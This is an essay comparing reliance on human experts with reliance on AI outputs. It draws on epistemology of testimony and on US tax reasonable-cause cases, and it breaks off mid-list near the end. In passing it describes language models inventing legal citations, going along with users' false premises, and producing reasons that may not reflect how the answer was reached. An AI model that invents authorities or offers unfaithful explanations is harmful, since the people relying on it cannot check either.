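# Trusting experts and trusting AI: delegated judgement in human organisations compared with reliance on AI outputs

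## What it means to rely on a judgement you cannot check

Delegated judgement means acting on someone else's answer to a question you cannot settle yourself. Patients take drugs on a doctor's advice, and company boards approve mergers based on a lawyer's opinion. Philosophers study the practice as part of the theory of testimony and expertise, and courts consider it when clients argue in their defence that they only followed an adviser's instructions. AI systems now answer many questions that people used to take to experts, and the people asking are often no better able to check an AI's answer than an expert's. There is disagreement about whether the reasons for accepting an expert's answer also apply to an AI's.

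A finance director at a mid-sized American manufacturer might have to sign a tax return that claims the federal research credit for a machine the company's engineers spent a year redesigning. The credit lowers a company's tax bill according to what it spent on qualifying research. She does not know whether the redesign qualifies, and few people would. In February 2026 the US Tax Court issued an 86-page opinion in *George v. Commissioner*, a dispute over the credit. *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice* (2026), a post on the blog Federal Tax Procedure, called the credit legally arcane and heavily dependent on the facts. The blogger, who writes about tax disputes, put himself in the "eyeglazing majority" who might only skim the opinion.

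A manager who wants to know whether her company qualifies for a tax credit can ask its own tax specialist. She has watched him work for years, knows which of his past positions the tax authority challenged, and can ask him a follow-up question and see whether he seems uncomfortable. She also knows that he likes to please the chief executive. She knows an outside firm less well, but she can check its credentials, telephone its other clients, get a signed opinion, and read the fee arrangement for signs of bias, since a firm that takes a percentage of the credit has a reason to find a large one. In both cases she can check what the opinion says about her own factory, but not whether the law, applied to those facts, gives the company the credit.

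An AI system gives her an answer in about a minute. She can look up every case it cites, reword the question to see whether the answer changes, and read how the system scored in published tests, but she still cannot check the legal conclusion itself. She may also miss what the answer leaves out. The RealClearMarkets opinion piece *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026) points out that if a filer does not know that a credit or deduction might apply, the model may never mention it, and the money goes unclaimed without anyone noticing. Human advisers overlook things too, but one who walks round the factory may notice something that nobody thought to ask about.

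The options can overlap, because the outside firm may itself put the question to an AI system. The director then relies on that system without knowing it, as well as on the firm's judgement of its output. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals*, professionals who use AI in matters before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must be able to evaluate whether its output is suitable. The director cannot make that evaluation, but she remains responsible. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the IRS, tells taxpayers not to rely on AI-generated responses to complex tax questions and reminds them that they are responsible for what their returns report.

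### Reliance, trust, deference and dependence

Once the director signs, she is relying on the opinion. Relying on a source means acting or believing on the expectation that its output is right, and it does not require certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites the philosopher Richard Holton, for whom relying on something to happen means planning around the supposition that it will. The director can write the credit into next year's budget and still worry that the opinion is wrong.

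To trust someone is to rely on them and also to expect them to respond to being relied on and to answer for failing. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner but does not betray him. Dormandy (2020), in her *Introduction* to a collection on trust and knowledge, explains the difference between reliance and trust by separating expecting *that* someone will do something from expecting it *of* them. A woman who has worked late may expect that her partner will wash the dishes, because he usually does on such evenings, without expecting it of him, because it is her turn. Similarly, Kant's neighbours reportedly set their clocks by his daily walk, but if he had overslept, they would have had no grounds for complaint against him when their clocks were wrong.

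The director expects the outside firm to read the engineers' notes before it gives an opinion. If nobody there reads them, her tax return is doubtful and she also has a legitimate complaint against the firm. Trust in this sense also includes expecting an answer that fits the needs of the person asking. Dormandy describes a guest with a nut allergy who asks what is in the snack bowl. The person answering should be surer than usual before replying. An adviser who knows that the company is about to be sold, and that the buyer will examine its tax history closely, has the same sort of reason for extra care. The director can rely on the firm without trusting it, for instance if she believes that only the fear of a lawsuit keeps it honest.

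The director can expect *that* the AI system's answer will be right. Philosophers disagree about whether she can sensibly expect anything *of* it, since many hold that only an agent can be a proper object of trust. Others use the word more loosely. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes one form of trust as no longer asking whether a thing will do its job, an attitude a climber can have towards a rope. By this definition, the director trusts the AI system once she stops checking its citations.

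To defer to a source is to adopt its judgement because the source made it, rather than because one has followed the reasons. If the specialist takes the director through the statute and she sees for herself why the redesign counts, she has no need to defer. If she can only tell the auditor that her tax people said so, she has deferred. She might also sign because the deadline is tomorrow while remaining unconvinced, in which case she relies on the specialist's judgement without deferring to it.

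Whatever the director decides, she is epistemically dependent, which means she needs someone else's evidence or competence to have good grounds for a belief. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes how deep this can go. The layman has not carried out the inquiry, could not carry it out, cannot assess the resulting evidence, and perhaps cannot even understand it. Hardwig argues that a belief held on such terms can still be rational. If the director ignored the specialist and made up her own mind, she would still be dependent, and she would be guessing.

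### Testing the answer and testing the source

A direct check tests the answer itself, for example by redoing a sum or running code. An indirect check tests the source: its record, its credentials, what it stands to gain. Most of the checks the director can make on the research credit are indirect, and even those depend on other people. Hardwig makes this point about a patient who wants to know whether a cardiologist is any good and has to ask other doctors. Clever questions might expose an obvious quack, but to detect subtler failings the patient would need to know what doctors know.

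Under American tax law, a taxpayer whose return turns out to be wrong can sometimes avoid a penalty by showing "reasonable cause", and relying on an adviser may count. The Supreme Court, in a passage quoted by the law firm Wood LLP, reasoned that most taxpayers cannot spot an error in substantive advice from an accountant or attorney, so relying on it is reasonable. Tax Stringer, a publication for accountants, sets out the test that later courts derived, which requires that the adviser was competent, that the taxpayer supplied the necessary and accurate information, and that the taxpayer actually relied on the advice in good faith. A taxpayer can meet all three conditions without having any view on whether the advice was right. In *George*, the Tax Court accepted reliance on an outside firm's advice about the same credit that the director is claiming.

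The U.S. Supreme Court made that remark in *United States v. Boyle* (1985), a case the taxpayer lost. An executor had hired an attorney to handle his mother's estate, handed over all the records, and asked from time to time about the tax return. The attorney said each time that it would be filed on time, but it was filed three months late. The Tax Adviser (2015) summarises the main holding as that taxpayers cannot delegate the duty to file on time. An executor who cannot judge his lawyer's reading of estate tax law can still check whether a deadline has passed, and it seems fair to expect more of him where checking is easy.

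Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. To find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, someone who divides by each prime number in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83, which goes in 97 times. Checking that answer takes a single multiplication. For a well-chosen number of six hundred digits, no published method would let ordinary computers find the factors in any useful time, but a laptop can multiply them back together in a fraction of a second. The person who receives such an answer can check it without knowing anything about where it came from.

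Advice on strategy is among the hardest to check. If a consultant recommends that a company enter the Brazilian market, the company can test that advice directly only by entering and waiting several years. Even then, nobody can observe how it would have done had it stayed out, and good or bad results might be due to luck.

Some parts of a tax opinion are easier for the director to check than others. She can redo the arithmetic, and a quick search will show whether the cited cases exist. That search is worth doing. Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* uses *Clinco*, a recent Tax Court case, to warn that authorities invented by AI can make a taxpayer's case collapse. A real case that does not support the point is much harder to catch, because somebody has to read it as a lawyer would. Judging whether the whole position would survive a challenge is harder still, and the director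 may never find out, since a return that the IRS never examines looks the same in the files whether or not the claim was sound. The easy checks are therefore good at exposing a bad opinion but rather poor at showing that an opinion is sound.

### Tool, teammate and specialist

How much the director has to check also depends on the terms on which she delegates the work. If she uses a calculator, it does the arithmetic, but she still decides which sum to do, which figures to enter and what the result means. Tax software similarly leaves its user responsible for knowing what must be filed, and the Tax Court has treated it that way. Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures* describes a company, Dealers Auto, that used a program to prepare forms it had to file with the IRS. The company blamed the program for not warning it that certain forms were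 due. The court rejected this argument because Dealers Auto had not shown that the software failed to work as intended, or that the company had adequate controls of its own for noticing a missed filing.

A director who works alongside a specialist shares in the judgement. If they go through the engineers' notes together, she can explain what the company was trying to do, he can explain which parts of that matter in law, and she can see how they reach the conclusion. She will not follow everything, but she will know roughly where the reasoning is weak. If the specialist works alone and gives her only his conclusion, she decides only whom to ask, what to tell him, and whether to act on his answer.

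An AI system can fill any of these roles, sometimes all of them in one afternoon. In *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, Pillay (2026) contrasts AI with the notebook, the calculator and the map, which each took over one mental process, whereas AI can also analyse, generate ideas and make decisions. Unlike a calculator, it is not always right. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Pillay interviewed, distinguishes delegating to such systems from cooperating with them, and says of the relationship that "it's not quite a person, but it certainly isn't a notebook." The screen doesn't show when the system moves from one role to another. The director may begin by having it tidy a table of wages, which she can check at a glance, and end by asking whether the redesign qualifies, but her confidence in the table gives her little reason to trust that answer.

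### How a language model produces an answer

The AI system in the director's case is a large language model, a program that generates text one word or part of a word at a time. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. They then train it further to favour answers that human raters approve or that pass automatic tests. Many current systems also search the web, run code or write out lengthy working before they answer, which often improves the result.

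This process produces fluent text more reliably than it produces true text. Legal citations follow a standard form, and a model can supply a party's name, a volume and a page number in that form whether or not the case exists. People who do not know a subject well often hesitate or speak clumsily, which gives the listener some warning, but a model's wrong answers may read exactly like its right ones. Giving the model documents to draw on helps but does not solve the problem. According to RealClearMarkets, legal AI systems that work this way still invent material at a noticeable rate, and models often fail to correct a user's false assumptions. If the director assumes in the question that the redesign was research, the model may answer on the same assumption.

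She also cannot follow how the model got from the question to the answer, a problem philosophers call opacity. The model's calculation consists of a vast number of arithmetical operations, none of which she could read as a step in a legal argument. She can ask for reasons and will get some, neatly set out, but the model generates them as it generates any other text, and they may not describe what produced the verdict. Its makers can give her only limited help because, as Nguyen remarks of machine-learning systems, even the people who build them do not understand their inner workings. She cannot inspect the specialist's mind either, but a second specialist could question him and judge his replies.

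### Two questions and three views

The director's position raises two questions. Is it sound for people to delegate judgements to others whose answers they cannot check? If so, do the same reasons apply to AI systems?

There are three main views on relying on AI. The first is that relying on an AI system is the same kind of dependence that people already have on experts, and that good evidence of reliability justifies it in the same way. The second is that experts deserve trust partly because they can commit themselves to the people who rely on them and answer for their failures, which AI systems cannot do. The third is a worry that people who hand over their thinking become less able to think for themselves, however good the answers are.

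## Why it can be rational to let experts think for you

### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig opens his paper with some things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He can imagine how he would get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much to gather in one lifetime. So either most of his beliefs are irrational, or a person can have a good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it.

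Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe a claim on an expert's word, without having the evidence for it oneself. Suppose A has good reasons to believe a claim, p, because she has done the research. B has not done the research, but he has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. He knows, for instance, that she has spent years on the subject. According to Hardwig, B then has a good reason to believe p too, even though everything he knows is about A rather than p.

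Hardwig thinks B's belief is rational even if B could neither do A's research nor judge it, because denying this has absurd consequences. In any complex culture, people together know far more than any one person could learn. If a rational belief required having the evidence oneself, most beliefs in such a culture would be irrational, and its members would each become less rational as they discovered more.

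Hardwig calls it a romantic ideal that B should work things out for himself where he can, though Kant made "think for oneself" one of his three rules for avoiding error. B could do without some experts, perhaps without any particular one, but if he tried to do without all of them he would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on his illness. B may raise an objection, and A may admit that it is good, but only someone with A's training can tell whether it is. B may therefore have to accept that his objection fails even though it still seems right to him.

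Hardwig also holds that B's reasons are not evidence for p, because the case for p is no stronger after B hears about A than before. A chain of people vouching for one another has to end with someone who examined the evidence. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, reports that later philosophers have moved away from this view, since a reliable person's word can properly be called evidence. Worsnip's usage fits B's situation better, because B should become more confident when he hears from A. But Hardwig's point still holds for the group. If ten people repeat what A told them, they add no evidence for p beyond what A already had.

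B can refuse to defer if A has a stake in the answer, is lying, won't admit a mistake because it would damage her standing, or is covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. Hardwig notes that such charges matter much more to a layman than to another expert. A fellow expert can test a biased colleague's argument and find the flaw, but a layman can judge only the person making it. This is why the finance director should read the outside firm's fee arrangement before its opinion.

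The experts may also disagree with one another. B can follow the best of them if he can tell who that is, and philosophers such as Alvin Goldman have proposed tests for this. Otherwise, Hardwig says, B must suspend belief or settle the matter on a basis he admits is not rational. The disagreement doesn't entitle B to trust his own judgement. Worsnip reports the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument that if the experts can't settle a question, it is probably very hard, and a layperson is even less likely to get it right. However, suspending belief doesn't always settle what to do. When her deadline arrives, the director must still either claim the credit or leave it out.

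### Ninety-nine authors

Experts depend on one another in much the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics article from the early 1980s, three and a half pages long, with 99 authors. It reported how readily high-energy light produces "charmed" particles, which exist only very briefly. One of the authors, William Bugg, told Hardwig what the work involved. The experiment was part of a series costing perhaps $10 million. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. The West Coast group spent about 60 person-years on its share, which was about a third of the analysis. Those figures alone add up to about 160 person-years.

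A physicist who tried to do all this alone would have wasted her time even if she had lived long enough, since Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years. She would also have lacked the skills. All 99 authors were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if their results required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig admits that the case is extreme, though less so in particle physics. Of the 42 articles on particles and fields that *Physical Review Letters* published in three months of 1983, only five had a single author.

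Hardwig reduces this kind of dependence to a chain of five people:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m is true, so is o.
- D knows that B knows that n and that C knows that o, and that if n and o are both true, so is p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

In the physics experiment, A might know that the cameras were sharp enough to show very short tracks, and B might know how much light entered the chamber. C relies on A and concludes that 37 of the 47 events meet all the team's criteria for inclusion in the calculation. D combines B's figure with C's count to work out how readily the light produces these particles, and E reads the result in a journal. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for that result.

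Hardwig thinks that someone must know the result, because otherwise much of science would not be knowledge, and he offers two accounts of who does. One is that D and E know it "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. The other is that the five people know it together although none of them knows it alone, so that E can say "we know" but not "I know". The first account requires philosophers to give up the old idea that a knower has the evidence. The second lets them keep that idea if they accept that a knower isn't always an individual. Hardwig leaves the choice to his readers, though he suspects they will find community knowledge easier to accept.

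Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, argues that vicarious knowledge is less strange than Hardwig makes it sound. Nobody can know something false, so if E knows that D knows p, E can work out that p is true. According to Kappel, the real difficulty is that scientists seldom know that colleagues in another specialty have done their part properly. They take it on trust, which is why Hardwig's later work stressed the expert's character. Kappel thinks that such trust can still produce knowledge if people reserve it for good sources and withdraw it when something looks wrong. This vigilance matters because errors accumulate along a chain. If A, B, C and D each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all four will be right only about 81% of the time, and E can't see who made a mistake.

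Knowing something vicariously may also not be enough for everyone in the chain. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who is away on the day a patient's results come in. A competent colleague only has time to tell her that it is pancreatic cancer, and she tells the patient. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis, but thinks she should not have announced it as his oncologist, because she could not have answered any questions about it. A journal's readers often need only the result, but someone who advises other people on it needs at least some of the reasons.

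### Why experts should not all agree too soon

Laypeople benefit from deferring to a community of experts, but the community would serve them less well if its members all deferred to one another. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to discover the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or they can guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to succeed, so each of them sensibly uses X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so none of them finds the structure.

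Kitcher uses simple mathematics to show when a community should divide its effort. In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra staff help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, k is 0.2 for both, and at most one of the methods will succeed. If all 20 use X-rays, the community has a 49% chance of finding the structure. If 11 use X-rays and nine build models, the chance rises to almost 70%, because beyond a certain point another chemist adds very little to the X-ray work but a good deal to the modelling.

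A chemist who only wants to use the better method has no reason to be one of the nine, but Kitcher suggests she might join them out of ambition. If there is a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, she may prefer the method with fewer rivals. With the same figures, chemists would keep switching until 14 used X-rays and six built models, which gives the community a 68% chance of success. Self-interest works less well when a method needs many people before it makes any progress, because nobody gains by switching to it alone. Kitcher thinks a laboratory director may then be needed to bring a whole team.

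Kitcher finds a real example in geology. During the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that the continents could not move, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks this benefited geology, even if du Toit's choice was irrational given the evidence of the time. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, likewise conclude that a mixture of mavericks and followers is ideal in many research domains, because the mavericks stimulate the followers to produce more.

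None of this justifies a layperson in simply preferring his own opinion. Du Toit could explore the unpopular theory because he was a geologist, which a layperson who disbelieves the geologists is not doing. But it does affect how much weight a layperson should give a consensus. Worsnip points out that extra experts add weight to an opinion only to the extent that they are independent of one another. If they had all followed the most respected person in the field, the layperson would be counting one opinion many times.

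### Replacing your own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the director has read a little about the tax credit and thought the redesign looked more like routine maintenance, but the tax specialist she consults says it qualifies. How should she treat her own opinion?

According to the preemption view, a layperson should let an expert's verdict on a question replace her other reasons, rather than weigh it against them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended this view in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), adapting it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. She compares it to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority may remember that he is late for work, but he doesn't weigh that against the red light. Zagzebski thinks this deference is justified if the layperson conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing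 what the expert believes than by working it out herself.

Lackey defends the total evidence view, on which an expert is an adviser whose judgement is one more piece of evidence, often a very strong one. She points to jurors, who hear experts from both sides and reach a verdict based on everything they have heard. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, also rejects preemption.

The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Raz, whom Lackey quotes, imagines someone who knows that he is wrong more often than an authority. He makes up his own mind first, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight whenever they differ. He does as well as the authority in the cases where this changes his mind, but keeps his own, higher rate of error in the cases where it doesn't. To do as well as the authority overall, he has to follow it every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a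 light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of the flashes and are right only about 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that a person could follow an expert every time without discarding his own reasons, by always giving the expert's word more weight than those reasons. She also denies that following the expert every time is the best policy, because someone who followed the expert except when he knew the expert was wrong would do better.

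### An expert who is right nine times in ten

Some numbers make it easier to see what is at stake. Suppose that an expert answers yes/no questions correctly 90% of the time and a layperson 60% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that yes and no are equally likely to begin with. Over 100 questions, they would on average do as follows:

| | Layperson right | Layperson wrong |
|---|---|---|
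| Expert right | 54 | 36 |
| Expert wrong | 6 | 4 |

The layperson and the expert agree on 58 questions, and the expert is right on 54 of them (about 93%). They disagree on 42, and she is right on 36 (about 86%). If the layperson always follows her, he gets 90 right. If he overrules her in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, he gets only 75, so Raz is right that deferring only some of the time leads to more mistakes.

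On either view, the layperson should accept the expert's answer every time, but the two views differ on how sure of it he should be. If he sets his own opinion aside, he will be 90% confident in every answer. If he weighs it, he will be 93% confident when he and the expert agree and 86% confident when they don't, so the chance of a mistake doubles from about 7% to about 14%. Suppose that an operation is worth having only if the diagnosis is at least 90% certain. A patient who weighs her own opinion would go ahead if she agreed with the surgeon and look for a second opinion if she didn't.

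Critics of preemption, including Jäger in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), have emphasised cases where the expert and the layperson agree. Dormandy gives the example of a botanist leading a mountain walk who identifies some purple flowers as Bavarian gentians. Under preemption, a walker who had already read enough to think so would have to stop relying on her reading. That seems wasteful, especially because the reading would still support her belief if the botanist turned out to be a fraud. Dormandy would let the walker keep the reasons that support the botanist but thinks that reasons against the botanist lose all their force. This cannot be quite right in the 90% and 60% example, because if the expert is right 90% of the time overall, and more often than that when the layperson agrees, she must be right less often when he disagrees.

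A defender of preemption can answer that real laypeople are not independent of experts in this way. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann assumes that an expert has normally considered all the relevant evidence, including whatever the layperson has. If so, the layperson's opinion may add nothing to the expert's, and 90% is the right confidence whether or not they agree. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the layperson has anything that the expert has not already considered.

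A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. The expert's verdict has a ratio of 9 to 1, because she is nine times as likely to give an answer when it is right as when it is wrong. The layperson's opinion has a ratio of only 1.5 to 1. When they disagree, the odds in her favour are 9 divided by 1.5, or 6 to 1, which is the 86% found above. To make her answer more likely wrong than right, he would need private evidence with a ratio above 9 to 1, which is far stronger than a hunch.

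People often think their evidence is stronger than it is. Worsnip reports that some philosophers therefore defend full deference as a rule for imperfect reasoners, who can't be relied on to give their own opinion as little weight as it deserves. People below a certain level of competence may do better not to try to weigh their own opinion at all. Someone without the training to read climate data makes a mistake by drawing conclusions from it, even if the conclusions happen to be correct. The rule is much less useful when the expert is only slightly better. In Jäger's example, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 78%. If their mistakes are independent, the better one is right in only 53% of their disagreements.

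### Absurd advice and corrupt communities

Zagzebski says that a patient whose physician tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life may conclude that the physician is not an authority after all. Lackey asks how the patient could notice that the advice is absurd if she has set aside her own reasons. Lackey thinks that following an expert except when there is strong evidence against him is just weighing the evidence.

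Grundmann answers that the patient sets aside only reasons that belong to the expert's field. She can still work out, without medical knowledge, that 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second. Jäger lists other grounds for doubt that Grundmann allows: other experts may disagree, the expert may have made a logical mistake, or the claim may have false implications in another field. But inside the expert's field, a layperson may have to accept claims that sound ridiculous, because some of them are true. Grundmann imagines a rope pulled tight around the equator. If someone adds 12 metres to it and lifts it evenly all the way round, it will be 1.9 metres from the ground, though most people guess almost nothing.

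The harder case is an authority whom a whole community wrongly trusts. Lackey describes someone who grew up among white supremacists. She may sincerely judge that she will do better by believing what her group teaches than by thinking for herself, because the group gave her the beliefs with which she makes that judgement. By Zagzebski's standard, it seems, her racism is rational. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) replies to critics that people can test their beliefs only by whether those beliefs survive conscientious reflection, now and in the future. She admits that people can resolve conflicts among their beliefs in more than one way. Her critics had described a father who cannot accept strong evidence that his son has died in the war, and could restore his peace of mind by dropping every belief that conflicts with his hope. Zagzebski says the question is which resolution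 is the most conscientious, which sometimes has a plain answer and sometimes does not. This reply does little to resolve the supremacist's case, because she may reflect as honestly as she can and still find nothing wrong with her beliefs.

Weighing all her evidence would not rescue her immediately either, since the group also controls most of what she hears, but it could help over time. Suppose she thinks her leader is right 90% of the time, and then has four separate experiences that are each twice as likely if he is wrong about some claim as if he is right. Together they favour his being wrong by 16 to 1, which outweighs the 9 to 1 odds she gave him of being right. If she sets each one aside because he has already spoken, they never add up. Lackey also warns that a follower who finally rejects her leader may have ignored so much evidence over the years that she has little left to go on.

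Deference can also expose people to harm from a real expert. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey argues that preemption gives cover to experts who abuse their position, as when a doctor touches patients improperly and calls it treatment. The doctor may know a lot about medicine, so a patient who judged him only by his knowledge would have no reason to doubt him. Her sense that something is wrong may be the best evidence she has, and she should not set it aside.

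### What the patient knows and the doctor doesn't

More often, a patient knows a fact that an honest doctor lacks. Suppose that a doctor who is right about such diagnoses 90% of the time blames a rash on a new antibiotic, but the patient remembers that the rash appeared the day before she took the first pill. If the antibiotic caused the rash, she could have that memory only by mistake, which has a probability of perhaps 2%. If something else caused it, the probability that she would have that memory might be 50%. Her memory is therefore 25 times as likely if the doctor is wrong, and the chance that he is right falls from 90% to about 26%. A weaker fact would not overturn his verdict. If she had once taken a similar drug without trouble, and that was twice as likely if he was wrong, he would still have an 82% chance of being right.

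Grundmann could say that preemption never applied here, since he presumes that an expert has considered the layperson's evidence and this doctor has not. Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, objects that a theory that does not apply whenever laypeople know something important gives no guidance in the cases he cares about most. His example is ACT-UP, the American campaign group formed during the AIDS crisis. Public health authorities had the credentials but did not respond to the group's concerns, and gay communities often knew things about living with the disease that officials did not. Some of the activists, most of whom had no scientific training, became scientific experts themselves.

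An easier remedy for the patient with the rash is to tell the doctor about the dates. If he changes his mind, she can defer to the new diagnosis. If he sticks to the old one and can explain why the dates don't matter, perhaps because he has found an earlier prescription for the same drug in her records, she should not count them against his diagnosis a second time. This is close to what Hardwig recommended, since the patient raises the objection and the doctor judges it. But if the doctor dismisses her without considering the dates, her evidence is as strong as it was before she spoke.

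## The view that relying on AI is the same kind of dependence

Hardwig's layman believes an expert because he has good reasons to think that she has good reasons. Someone who accepts an answer from a computer program may doubt that it has reasons at all. Philosophers who think the two cases are alike therefore tend to rest their argument on reliability:

1. It is rational to defer to a source if you have good grounds to think it more reliable than you are on questions of that kind.
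2. Being unable to follow the source's reasons does not take those grounds away.
3. In some domains, people have good grounds to think that certain AI systems are more reliable than they are.
4. So it is rational to defer to those systems in those domains.

The argument does not require an AI system to understand the question or care who is asking. Majszak and Sartori (2026) stress this in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* when replying to Boisseau, who rejects the comparison between AI and experts. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

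The argument clearly works in chess. A club player who asks a chess program for the best move often can't see why the move is good, and sometimes a grandmaster can't either. But if the club player wants the best move, he would be foolish to prefer his own, because programs have beaten the strongest human players for many years, in games whose results nobody disputes. People disagree about how many other questions are like this.

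An AI system can also be more reliable than its user but less reliable than an expert the user could ask. If the finance director would be right about the research credit 60% of the time, an AI system 80% and her tax specialist 90%, she would do better to follow the AI system than her own judgement, and better still to ask the specialist.

### Human judgement is opaque too

Hospitals employ radiologists without knowing how their brains work. A radiologist who sees a tumour on a scan can't describe how her brain processed the image. If a colleague asks why she thinks it is a tumour, she can point to a ragged edge, but she may have noticed the edge only after making up her mind. The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors have argued that people who object to AI systems because they are opaque may be applying a double standard, since human judgement is opaque too.

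In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) lists opacity among the similarities between experts and AI systems, but gives it a different name in each case. Other people can't follow the justification for an expert's claim, and they can't explain how an AI system arrived at its output.

A justification that one person can't follow may be clear to someone else. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) imagines a physicist who accepts a theorem from a mathematician without being able to judge the proof. She knows that he is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed his work. According to Duede, these are good grounds only because there is a proof and competent people can evaluate it. Deep learning systems learn from examples by adjusting the numbers in a large network. Duede argues that even if such a system has reasons for its output,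 nobody can evaluate them. Some techniques estimate how the output would change if the input were slightly different, but nobody has to work out an expert's reasons from how she would have answered another question.

Critics of opaque AI may therefore be applying a single standard, that somebody should be able to examine the case for a claim. But Duede was writing about systems that produce a prediction or a classification. A language model can write out a proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how the model produced it, and a mathematician can check it on the physicist's behalf. A tax lawyer could likewise check an AI system's argument about the research credit. Duede's objection is strongest when the system gives an answer without an argument, or when nobody competent reads the argument. The director would be in that position if she copied the system's answer straight into the tax return.

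### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, discuss an influential 2019 article in which London compared AI with medicine. He called medical knowledge "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", because doctors often know that a drug tends to help patients recover but have no theory that explains why. Machine learning systems also find associations without a theory, and in ways that nobody can follow. Medical researchers make up for the lack of theory by testing drugs in controlled trials, and London suggested that people could come to accept AI in a similar way.

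One objection is that doctors can apply the results of a drug trial to the next patient because human bodies are much alike, whereas an AI system may succeed in a test because of something that later cases lack. Ratti and Zuchowski describe systems that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied on differences between collections of images, probably including how the patients were positioned. Drugs can fail in this way too, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant, but doctors usually have a better idea of what to watch for.

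Ratti and Zuchowski think an AI system should be compared with the whole process of learning how to use a drug, rather than with the drug itself. A molecule becomes a treatment only when researchers have found out the dose, the timing, which patients it helps and what it does for them. An AI system needs similar information, which they call a "learning ensemble". This covers the conditions in which the system works, including its users, equipment and underlying data; how well it performs, including for particular groups of people; and what its output is for. They also distinguish reliability in the setting where developers built the system from reliability in a new one. A hospital considering buying a system has to compare its own patients, equipment and purposes with those on record.

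How an AI prediction is used can matter as much as its accuracy. One system ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of dying, which was accurate because hospitals treated them intensively. But a doctor who used the ranking to decide which patients to admit might have sent them home. To find this mistake, people needed to know what the data recorded and what the doctor wanted to decide, and they could learn both without looking inside the model.

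Ratti and Zuchowski's most striking example is a 2020 study that claimed to detect cancer from traces of microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy. The researchers took genetic data from human tumours, classified 7.2% of the sequences as non-human because they matched the standard human genome poorly, and looked them up in a database of microbes. But tumours have many mutations, so those sequences might have been human, and microbe databases contain a good deal of mislabelled human DNA. Some of the microbes the system picked out live in extreme environments and had never been found in people. In 2023 another team showed that the findings were invalid.

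The critics found the fault by examining the data and the results, which supports the claim that people can sometimes judge an opaque system. However, they were specialists who knew what to look for. To a layperson who saw only the accuracy figure, deferring to the system would have looked well justified.

### What makes a process reliable

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a more general defence of relying on opaque computation, which they call computational reliabilism. They were writing about computer simulations, many of which have more steps than any person could check. They start from Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next one will be good, but a lucky one from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek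 conclude that researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even though they can't follow every step.

On Goldman's theory, people can have a justified belief without knowing that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek want scientists to have reasons for thinking so, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation: researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
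- Robustness analysis: they see whether models with different structures give the same result. One team compared an epidemic simulation that represented individual Italians with another that represented linked populations.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
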